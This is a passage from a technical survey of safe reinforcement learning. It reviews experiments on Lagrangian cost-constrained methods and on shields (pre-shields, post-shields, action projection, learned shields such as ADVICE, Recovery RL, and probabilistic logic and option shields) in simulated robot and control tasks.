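Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough study of Lagrangian methods on this suite in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks, using 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. For each task, they first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten runs each, to map how much reward the algorithm could earn at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for a given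 budget with the ordinary update and with a PID update.

Each task had a tight and a loose budget: 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for velocity. Counting how often a method's average cost over the last 5% of training met the budget gives this result:

| | Tight budget (8 tasks) | Loose budget (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 6 | 3 |
| Ordinary update | 7 | 5 |
| PID update | 3 | 6 |

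No method was best in every case. The ordinary update met the budget in 12 of the 16 cases and exceeded it by less than 3 in the other four. The worst PID result was a cost of 27.5 against a budget of 10.

The PID results are weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier when the cost is 25 over budget. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values thousands of times larger. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the one most commonly used in practice, so the results may still show what a typical user would get.

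Several runs achieved high returns within their cost budgets. When the Point robot had to drive in a circle with a budget of 25, the PID method achieved a return of 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, the highest return of any method at either budget. The one-legged Hopper robot, trained with the ordinary update, achieved a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, also with a budget of 25. The best method that stayed within a budget of 400 achieved 1,713, so the stricter limit reduced the return by only about 2%.

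On other tasks, a tighter budget removed nearly all the reward. In the button task, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 cut the best return within budget from 5.4 to 0.5. The numerical limit is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a task is. Difficulty depends on how much reward the agent loses for each unit of cost it avoids, and this can change within a single task. For Hopper, the loss is steep at costs below about 25, smaller between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. Reporting results at only one budget can make a method look good or bad depending on the budget chosen, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing several.

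The average cost can also meet the budget when some individual runs exceed it. In the button task, the PID method had an average cost of 24.9 against a budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so some runs must have gone over. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Their main results cover the end of training, and they do not report the total cost accumulated during training.

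Papers that introduce newer algorithms often report better results. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the cost limit and reports that its method stayed within the limit on every task tested. Such results show that the tasks are solvable, but a method's developers usually also choose its settings and the methods it is compared with.

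### Why learning is slow or unstable

Researchers have offered at least four explanations: the objective changes with the multiplier, the learner underestimates future cost, costs are rare or delayed, and the reward and cost gradients conflict. All four are plausible, and each calls for a different remedy. To isolate one, an experiment has to vary that factor and hold the others fixed.

**A moving objective.** The experiments by Stooke and colleagues come closest to isolating the multiplier's effect, because they kept the environment and the learning algorithm the same and changed only how the multiplier moved. Both the swings in cost and the reward changed with it. This is good evidence that the multiplier's movement causes oscillation and that moving it too violently slows the learning of the task.

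Results varied widely in the fixed-multiplier runs of Spoor and colleagues even though the objective never changed, so a moving objective isn't the only cause of unreliable results. In the Ant task with a budget of 400, a fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 506 with a standard deviation of 296, compared with 323 and 163 for the ordinary update. The ordinary update also had the smaller spread in cost on the other three velocity tasks at that budget. Unlike a fixed multiplier, an adjustable one can correct a run that drifts over budget. Theory gives one possible reason for the spread: very different policies can score equally, or nearly so, at the same multiplier. The runs could also have got stuck at different local optima, and the study doesn't separate these possibilities.

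A designer can't easily avoid the problem by guessing a good multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to new tasks without retraining, looked for the largest fixed multiplier that kept at least 75% of the unconstrained return. That multiplier ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. PID control replaces this guess with others because, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, it has more settings to tune.

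**Errors in estimated future cost.** Most of these algorithms train a second network, the *cost critic*, to predict how much cost will follow an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared its predictions with the true cost, measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated cost in both CPO and PID Lagrangian training.

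The bias arises because the learner looks for actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two predictions is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, which averages 9. The errors cancel out for each action separately, but not once the learner picks the lower prediction.

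*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that such errors matter more for cost than for reward. A critic that underestimates every action's reward by 5 still ranks the best action first, but one that underestimates cost by 5 makes a policy with a cost of 30 appear to meet a budget of 25. This argument applies most directly to methods that compare predicted cost with the budget. In the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier depends on the measured cost of episodes, so a uniform prediction error wouldn't affect it. Errors would still be harmful if the critic underestimated the cost of dangerous actions more than that of safe ones, because the policy would then favor the wrong actions.

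Gao and colleagues tested a remedy, an algorithm that stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. They report far fewer violations with similar reward. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a penalty near known hazards would make an agent more careful even if its critic were accurate. A cleaner test would replace only the critic's predictions with the measured values. These experiments establish that the critic is biased but don't show how much that bias contributes to violations.

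Ray and colleagues point out that agents trained with standard model-free methods that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Theory also predicts that agents need more data to learn about rare or delayed damage.

Rare or delayed cost remains a conjecture as an explanation of the benchmark results above, and Safety Gym is poorly suited to testing it. A robot in a danger zone incurs a cost immediately and at every step, and the budget of 25 per 1,000 steps is suited to tasks where unsafe contact is common. The Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 51% of PPO's return in the sparser environments and 15% in the denser ones, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cost frequency, because adding hazards also blocks more routes to the goal. An experimenter could isolate rarity by replacing a cost of 1 at every unsafe step with a cost of 100 at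 one unsafe step in a hundred, chosen at random. The expected cost of every policy would stay the same, and only the learner's information would get worse. Delaying the cost signal by a fixed number of steps would test the effect of delay.

**Conflicting gradients.** A *gradient* is the direction in which small changes to the network's weights raise reward or cost fastest. The Lagrangian method combines the two gradients. If the changes that raise reward also raise cost, the gradients partly cancel and the policy may hardly change.

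Some conflict is unavoidable. Where the best policy uses the whole budget, and reward and cost vary smoothly with the weights, that policy satisfies

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\lambda\,\nabla J_C(\pi),$$

so any small change that raises reward also raises cost. An experimenter who finds the two gradients in conflict may simply have found a learner close to the solution. To show that conflict holds learning back, the experimenter would have to find policies that could still gain reward without extra cost, and show that the combined update misses the improvement.

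On a task with several cost constraints, *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID Lagrangian method with *gradient shaping*, a technique that reduces cancellation and overlap among the constraints' gradients. Cost still followed the limits stably only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, so easing the conflict among constraints didn't remove the sensitivity to how the multipliers move. The experiment examined only conflict among constraints and doesn't show how much harm comes from conflict between reward and cost.

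## Experiments with shields that have a correct model

With a correct model, a worst-case shield should prevent all safety violations in simulation, and in the experiments below it did. The experiments are more informative about learning, because the safety proofs don't cover how shielding affects learning speed or final reward.

### From grid worlds to drones

Alshiekh and colleagues published the original experiments in 2017. In one grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In another, it had to avoid a second robot that circled the middle of the grid. They also tested shields on a simulated car driving around a block, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the hot-water tank.

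In the grid worlds, only unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing but did not change how well the agent played. In the tank task, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The tasks were small, and computing a shield for the grid worlds, the car or the tank took at most two seconds.

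*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds two demonstrations from 2025, both with pre-shields. In the first, a drone delivers a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target, with a penalty for each collision and a small one for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and converged much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

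In the second demonstration, the only danger is wind, which has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The shields look 20 steps ahead, with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes but not to higher rewards. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of 0.

The unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of zero, it had to fly all the way around them, and the extra steps reduced its reward. If a crash would take two gusts in a row, its probability is 0.05² = 0.0025. A threshold of 0.03 permits that risk, but a threshold of zero forbids it, which may leave no permitted route through a windy gap between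 buildings.

A shield only removes options, so it can't raise the highest reward available. The unshielded agent could in principle have flown the same route as the agents with a small risk allowance. It earned less because its training didn't find that route, whereas the shielded agents searched with the riskiest options already removed.

In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer reported similar results with TempestPy, their shielding software. In their first task, the agent walks along a cliff above lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. Agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

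In the second task, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent learned quickly and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and the number of catches rose steadily. In the first drone demonstration, by contrast, the unshielded agent eventually matched the shielded one. How much a shield helps learning therefore seems to depend on how hard the danger is to avoid by trial and error.

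### When the shield has the simulator's own rules

In these experiments, the designers could take the shield's model from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues gave their grid-world shields a precise model of the grid. TempestPy generates the model from the environment's definition, so the model matches the environment by construction.

As in the train simulations, zero violations under these conditions are weak evidence that a shield would keep a real machine safe. If the designer enters a slip probability of 0.1 for a floor where the true probability is 0.2, the simulator and the shield contain the same mistake, and the experiment can't reveal it.

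The gains in learning speed also come from agents whose shields had a correct model of the danger. The comparison agents had penalties in the reward but no shield or cost constraint, so the experiments don't show whether a shield would do better than a Lagrangian method.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the agent has to infer part of its situation. Their software keeps a list of every state the environment could be in, given the observations and actions so far. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 1 litre, a first reading of 50 leaves 49, 50 and 51 on the list. After each action, the software works out which states could follow and removes any that don't fit the new observation.

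The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every list that could result. It also keeps the agent out of dead ends, where it could no longer reach its goal. This requires the designer to know exactly which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to prevent harm, the model may include some transitions that never happen.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield and the list separately, which helps to distinguish the effect of the mechanism from that of the information. Most comparisons vary both together. Agents that had the list but no shield still made unsafe choices, some even after training, and the list sped up learning less than the shield did. Blocking therefore had an effect that this information alone did not. However, the shield also uses knowledge that isn't in the list, which covers where the agent might be now but not what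 could happen next.

One of their examples shows how a shield can speed up learning. An agent starts at a junction with three exits, which lead to a dead end, the goal, and a region with a small chance of disaster. If it chooses at random, it takes the exit to the goal in only a third of its episodes. The dangerous exit may look better for a while if rewards there arrive sooner and no disaster has happened yet. A shield closes the other two exits, so the agent learns something about the route to the goal in every episode.

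### Why learning converges under a fixed shield

A shield changes the consequences of the agent's choices, so it isn't obvious that a learning algorithm will still converge. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it will, because the agent is simply solving a different MDP:

1. Each state of the new MDP combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. For the tank, this adds the time that the valve must still hold its setting.
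2. A pre-shield deletes the forbidden actions from each state. A post-shield keeps them, but gives each one the transition probabilities and reward of its replacement.
3. The result is an ordinary MDP. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in any MDP therefore converges here too, and the policy it finds is the best one the shield permits.

The argument requires the agent to see the shield's state. Suppose the agent sees only the water level and chooses "close" at 50 litres. If the valve opened a second ago, the shield keeps it open, but if it opened five seconds ago, the valve closes. The same action then has different results in what looks to the agent like the same state. When the safety rule and the model depend only on the current observation, the shield needs no memory and the agent doesn't need to see the shield's state.

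The shield must also stay the same throughout training. If it picks among several safe replacements at random, the probabilities must remain constant. The argument doesn't directly cover a shield that relaxes its threshold as the agent improves. It also doesn't establish how long learning takes. Many algorithms that use neural networks have no convergence guarantee even without a shield.

### Assigning the reward after a replacement

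With a post-shield, the agent may choose one action and receive the reward for another. Suppose it picks "open" at 95 litres, the shield sends "close", and the heater uses 3 units of energy in the next second. There are several ways to record this:

| Method | Value recorded for "open" | Value recorded for "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the replacement | −3 | None |
| Punish the refused action | A penalty, say −10 | −3 |
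| Credit both actions | −3 | −3 |

If the agent ignores the replacement, it learns nothing about closing the valve and credits the result to opening it, which never happened. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends attaching the reward to the action the shield chose. The other two methods, both from Alshiekh and colleagues, do this and differ only in what they record for the refused action. One records a penalty, which teaches the agent to stop proposing that action. The other records the same reward for both actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer "close", which is harmless as long as the shield remains in place.

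Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of up to three actions. The shield carried out the first safe one, and the agent could learn about up to four actions in a single step. In the grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for refused ones found the best path. The penalties probably interfered with exploration, though the evidence comes from one small task. They can't have made the best path less valuable, because an agent can follow it without proposing an action that the shield refuses.

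A pre-shield avoids the problem because the agent picks only actions that the environment will carry out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks both arrangements. *Masking* restricts the agent to safe actions, as a pre-shield does. *Replacement* substitutes either a randomly sampled safe action or a command from a fail-safe controller. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. The benchmark combines sampled replacement and projection with different ways of recording what happened, including adding a penalty, recording the safe action in place of the proposed one, or doing both. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that projection can impair learning.

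### When many proposals become one action

Projection is common for machines with continuous controls, such as an accelerator. In state s, it turns a proposed action a into

$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a\ \text{safe in}\ s}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde a-a\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a train may safely accelerate at no more than 0.2 m/s². The shield reduces proposals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.2, so all three lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the best acceleration is 0.1, an agent that proposes 0.6 should lower its proposal. But if it proposes 0.5, the train still accelerates at 0.2, so the agent gets no sign that it is moving in the right direction.

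How this affects learning depends on where the designer puts the projection. If the designer treats it as part of the environment, the agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward, has to learn the value of each proposal. An accurate critic gives 0.3 and 0.9 the same value, so the policy has no slope to follow between them.

The other option is to treat the projection as the last layer of the policy. The critic then judges only safe actions, and the policy's weights θ change in the direction

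$$\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\;\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{\tilde a}Q(s,\tilde a),\qquad \tilde a=\Phi(s,a).$$

For the train, Φ(s, a) is the smaller of a and 0.2. Its derivative is zero whenever a is above 0.2, so the product is zero regardless of what the critic has learned. With several controls, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the safety boundary disappears, so the policy can still move along the boundary. It can get stuck at a corner where several limits meet.

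Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms with randomised policies, even the individual updates are identical. The choice of arrangement matters for deterministic policies because the gradient through the projection always vanishes in the blocked direction, whereas the critic in the first arrangement is completely flat only if it is perfectly accurate. Small errors in the critic can leave a slope that happens to help.

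Both arrangements have remedies. If the projection is part of the environment, the designer can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. If it is part of the policy, the designer can add that distance to the training loss, which pulls proposals towards the boundary of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues also propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can draw the policy into the interior of the set.

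They tested these options on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, and returns closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it shows the best result among the settings tried.

| Task | In the environment | In the policy | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
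| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Running a battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Putting the projection in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks without a remedy, as the theory suggests, but better on three with one. This advantage is partly an effect of selection, because the last column shows the best of eight settings and the penalty column shows the best of four. It also required 3.5 to 12.5 times as much training time. Treating the projection as part of the environment is therefore a sensible default.

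### Taking the shield away after training

An agent that has always trained with a shield may not have learned to be safe without one. It has not experienced the harm that the shield prevented, and if refused actions carry no penalty, nothing trains it to stop proposing them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examines this dependence. *Run-time assurance* is an engineering term for a safeguard that monitors a controller's commands and modifies unsafe ones, much like a post-shield. The study trained 880 agents and averaged the results for each combination of methods over ten random seeds to limit the influence of a few lucky runs.

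Markgraf and colleagues' intervention counts show how much a trained policy can rely on its safeguard. The table compares TD3 agents trained without a penalty to those trained with the largest penalty. For both groups, the projection was part of the environment and stayed active during testing.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, with penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, with penalty |
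|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Battery and heat pump | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

Without a penalty, the quadrotor's safeguard corrected the policy almost constantly. A designer who tested only the combined system could easily credit the policy with safe control that came from the projection. The penalty greatly reduced the corrections and improved the return. On the pendulum, where there was almost nothing to correct, the same penalty made the agent much worse at its task. Among obstacles, it led to more corrections. The shortest safe route there runs along the edge of the unsafe region, so safety and reward conflict.

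*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the safeguard and its penalty together. Its agents choose a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Without the safeguard and penalty, the wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The safeguarded agents could evidently wait longer, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the penalty.

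Carr and colleagues found that when the shield is removed suddenly, the agent remembers some good decisions but still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. If the shield's influence fades gradually, the agent can learn to imitate it and keep most of what it gained. They recommend gradual withdrawal mainly for shields that are too cautious, in tasks where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical. While the shield fades, the agent again learns from its own mistakes, and a test without violations covers only the situations that came up in it. The shield therefore has to stay on where a single violation would be unacceptable.

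## Experiments with shields that have no dynamics model

A designer who can't write down an environment's dynamics can still build a shield. The shield can learn from recorded failures which actions are dangerous, or the designer can write rules about danger that leave out most of how one state leads to the next. Both approaches have greatly reduced violations in simulation, but neither reliably eliminates them the way a worst-case shield with a correct model does.

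### Learning from crashes

Bethell and colleagues call their shield ADVICE. It is a post-shield for continuous states and actions, and it works in six steps:

1. **Collect.** The agent trains without protection for 1,000 episodes while the algorithm records its state–action pairs.
2. **Label.** A pair counts as unsafe if the next state ends the episode in failure. It counts as safe if it opens an episode or leads directly to the goal. The algorithm sets all other pairs aside as inconclusive.
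3. **Encode.** A neural network called a *contrastive autoencoder* turns each labelled pair x into a point h(x) with two coordinates. Training minimises ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² when x and x′ have the same label, and max(0, m − ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²) when they don't. Safe pairs therefore cluster together, away from unsafe ones. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original pair from its point.
4. **Vote.** When the agent proposes an action, the shield encodes it and finds the five nearest labelled points. It approves the action if at least K of them are safe, and K is 4 by default.
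5. **Replace.** If the vote fails, the shield divides each control into a few settings and puts every combination to the same vote. It carries out the approved action that the agent's critic values most.
6. **Adapt.** After each episode, K can move up or down by one, between 3 and 5.

Suppose a car is heading for a pillar and the votes come out like this:

| Command | Safe neighbours out of 5 | Predicted value |
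|---|---|---|
| Straight on (proposed) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Slight left | 4 | 1.9 |
| Hard left | 5 | 1.5 |
| Brake | 5 | 0.6 |

With K = 4, the shield blocks "straight on" and steers slightly left. With K = 3 it would let the car continue straight, and with K = 5 it would steer hard left.

If no command gets enough votes, the shield lets the original action through. Bethell and colleagues argue that the action with the highest expected reward is then the best choice. But the shield could brake or pick the command with the most safe neighbours, since the votes already indicate that some commands look less dangerous than others.

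To adapt K, the shield compares the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation, μ_r, with the share of the last 25, μ_d. It raises K if μ_r > μ_d + σ and lowers K if μ_r < μ_d − σ, where σ = √(μ_d(1 − μ_d)). After two crashes in 25 episodes, μ_d is 0.08 and σ is 0.27, so K rises only if both crashes happened in the last three episodes. K cannot fall, because the lower limit is −0.19 and μ_r is never negative. The limit is negative whenever μ_d is below one half, so the formula as written would never relax the shield of a reasonably safe agent. In the example run that Bethell and colleagues describe, however, K falls when μ_r equals the lower limit, which suggests that their software replaces a negative limit with zero.

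A bigger problem is that the labels mark only the last action before a violation as unsafe. If the tank's valve opens at 97 litres and the inflow is at least 1 litre a second more than the outflow, an overflow three seconds later is certain. Only the action in the last second gets the label "unsafe", and by then no safe action is left. The encoder may place earlier actions near the unsafe ones because the situations look alike, but its training does not require this.

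Bethell and colleagues also prove that the probability of misjudging an action is at most exp(−γ²/2σ²), where γ is now the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe point and σ is the noise in the encoding. The proof assumes that a new safe action lies closer to the safe points than to the unsafe ones by about γ, which is most of what a designer would want proved.

### How much ADVICE reduces violations

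Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE in Safety-Gymnasium with a simulated car that detects obstacles by lidar. The car has to reach a goal near a fixed wall of six obstacles, reach a goal among six randomly placed obstacles, press the correct one of four buttons, or drive fast circles around three obstacles. In all four tasks, a collision ends the episode. They compared ADVICE with the same learning algorithm using no protection, either of two Lagrangian methods, a conservative safety critic, or a table of past failures. They trained each method five times on each task.

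Once its shield was active, ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than the other methods. One of the Lagrangian learners also reduced violations, though by less, and the safety critic made little difference. The table never blocked an action, because the car's 32 or so sensor readings never came close enough to a recorded failure.

ADVICE reached its goals about as often as the other methods but earned somewhat less reward. In the wall task, the unprotected agent drove between the obstacles, while ADVICE went around them and lost reward because the reward function penalises every move away from the goal. When Bethell and colleagues doubled the time limit in the task with random obstacles, the difference in reward nearly disappeared.

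The 50% figure covers only episodes 1,000 to 2,000, with every method's count reset to zero at episode 1,000. Suppose an unprotected agent crashes in 300 of every 1,000 episodes. A shield that halves this rate after episode 1,000 reduces the total over 2,000 episodes from 600 to 450, a drop of only 25%. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still ends up with fewer violations than the Lagrangian learner, which applies its constraint from the first episode. Activating the shield earlier avoids some crashes during data collection, but it gives the shield fewer examples to learn from and makes it less effective.

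A shield can also learn from crashes collected in a different environment. One trained among random obstacles cut violations in the wall task by more than half over 1,000 episodes. A designer could therefore collect the crashes in a simulator, if it resembles the real machine closely enough.

These tasks are hard for cost-constrained learners because a collision produces a cost only once, at the end of the episode. In a fifth task, hazards impose a cost at every step and don't end the episode. The paper's main text reports that ADVICE had the lowest cost there, but its appendix describes ADVICE as on par with the cost-based methods over the full training run. This fits the conjecture that rare costs hold Lagrangian methods back, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

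### Safety critics and recovery policies

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates the probability of a future failure, so it can warn several steps ahead. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where c is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. If γ_risk is 0.9, a certain crash ten steps away gives a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, the shield would step in up to 11 steps before the crash.

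The fallback is a learned *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce Q_risk. A separate policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the Q_risk of that policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold.

Both the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded data before the task begins, and this data must include violations. The recordings can come from a person who demonstrates failures under controlled conditions or from accidents during earlier tasks, and they needn't show the robot succeeding at a task. The failures still have to happen, but the designer can choose a time and place where they do little damage.

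After an intervention, Recovery RL records the outcome as if the robot had carried out the action that the task policy proposed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends the opposite, crediting the action that the shield chose. Thananjeyan and colleagues reason that the task policy in effect acts in a modified environment where dangerous proposals lead to a recovery. The policy has to learn what these proposals lead to, or it may keep making them. This approach works only while the recovery policy remains in place. The recovery policy also continues to learn during the task, so the proof of convergence under a fixed shield doesn't apply.

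Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five others that handle reward and safety in a single objective. On six simulated tasks, it balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times more efficient. A method can improve on this measure by succeeding more often without reducing violations, so the figures do not mean 2 to 20 times fewer violations.

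Conservative safety critics also need examples of failure, but they are designed to overestimate risk. They did poorly in the experiments by Bethell and colleagues, who attribute this to the small number of violations in the data. Recovery RL avoids much of this problem by providing examples of failure in advance.

### Rules and noisy detectors

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, begin with rules instead of failures. The designer writes these rules as a short logic program, for example "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". Detectors supply the probability of each fact. If a detector gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

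The shield then asks how likely each action would be if we knew that the outcome was safe. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{safe})=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the agent would accelerate with probability 0.75 and brake with probability 0.25, and braking is always safe:

| | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded probability |
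|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21/0.46 = 0.46 |
| Brake | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25/0.46 = 0.54 |

The shield raises the probability of a safe step from 0.46 to 0.67. If the program is correct, reweighting actions by their safety probability cannot make a policy less safe. If X is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, then the original policy is safe with probability E[X] and the shielded policy with probability E[X²]/E[X]. The second value is at least as large as the first because E[X²] ≥ E[X]².

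The guarantee is weak, however. The car still has a 33% chance of crashing in this step, whereas a shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 would forbid accelerating. The result also depends on the original policy. If that policy accelerates 99% of the time, the reweighted policy still accelerates 97% of the time, so the agent itself has to learn to be safer.

The formula helps with this because it is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change to the policy network changes the shielded policy. Suppose a shield blocks acceleration completely, the car brakes instead, and the outcome is worse than expected. An algorithm that doesn't account for the shield makes braking less likely, which pushes the agent towards the blocked action. Differentiating through the formula avoids this update, because the shielded probability of braking is 1 whatever the policy network outputs.

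Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of −α log P(safe | s) for the shielded policy, where α sets the penalty's weight. The logic program calculates the safety of every available action, including those the agent doesn't take, so the agent doesn't have to crash into an obstacle to learn not to accelerate towards one.

The experiments tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks: collecting stars among fires, collecting stars while avoiding moving ghosts, and driving around a track without touching the grass. The comparison shield used the same detectors and rules but rounded each reading to yes or no and rejected unsafe actions. The table gives violations during training with noisy detectors, averaged over five runs and scaled separately for each version.

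| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| One ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The average return was 0.68 with the probabilistic shield, 0.62 with the rejecting shield and 0.64 without a shield, so the added safety didn't lower reward overall.

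Comparing the two shields with perfect detectors and no penalty isolates the benefit of differentiating through the shield. Both should then permit the same actions, so the main remaining difference is how the agent learns. Averaged over the six versions, the rejecting shield had violations of 0.58 and a return of 0.60, while the differentiable one had violations of 0.44 and a return of 0.73. Adding the penalty reduced violations further, to 0.34. The penalty's weight has to be moderate. With noisy detectors, the highest weight tested gave lower returns than a weight of 1 in all six versions and more violations in most of them.

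On the smoother track, the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield. Its rules refer to grass next to the car but not to the car's speed, so the shield can't detect when the car is going too fast to stay on the track. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with such incomplete rules must sometimes act a little unsafely to learn.

Rules that look further ahead reduce violations, but the time needed to evaluate them grows quickly. In the ghost task, extending the horizon from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and increased the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds.

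### Learning the safety of a longer manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the horizon by learning instead of calculating. An *option* is a course of action that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The designer supplies the options and the one-step rules, and a critic learns how likely each option is to remain safe until it ends:

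$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

Here β(s′) is the probability that option o ends in state s′. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for s towards the right-hand side, evaluated at the state that followed, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. The shield then reweights the options as Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

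For the tank, a natural option is "open the valve for three seconds". At 97 litres, a one-step rule allows opening the valve, because the level can't exceed 99 litres a second later. With the flow probabilities from the earlier risk calculation, the critic would learn that the option stays safe with probability 0 at 97 litres and 0.972 at 95 litres. These values match the risks calculated by a shield with a full model.

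Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians, who block the shortest route during school hours. A large map adds a forbidden military zone. On a smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, which imitates a car that can't stop immediately. The rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

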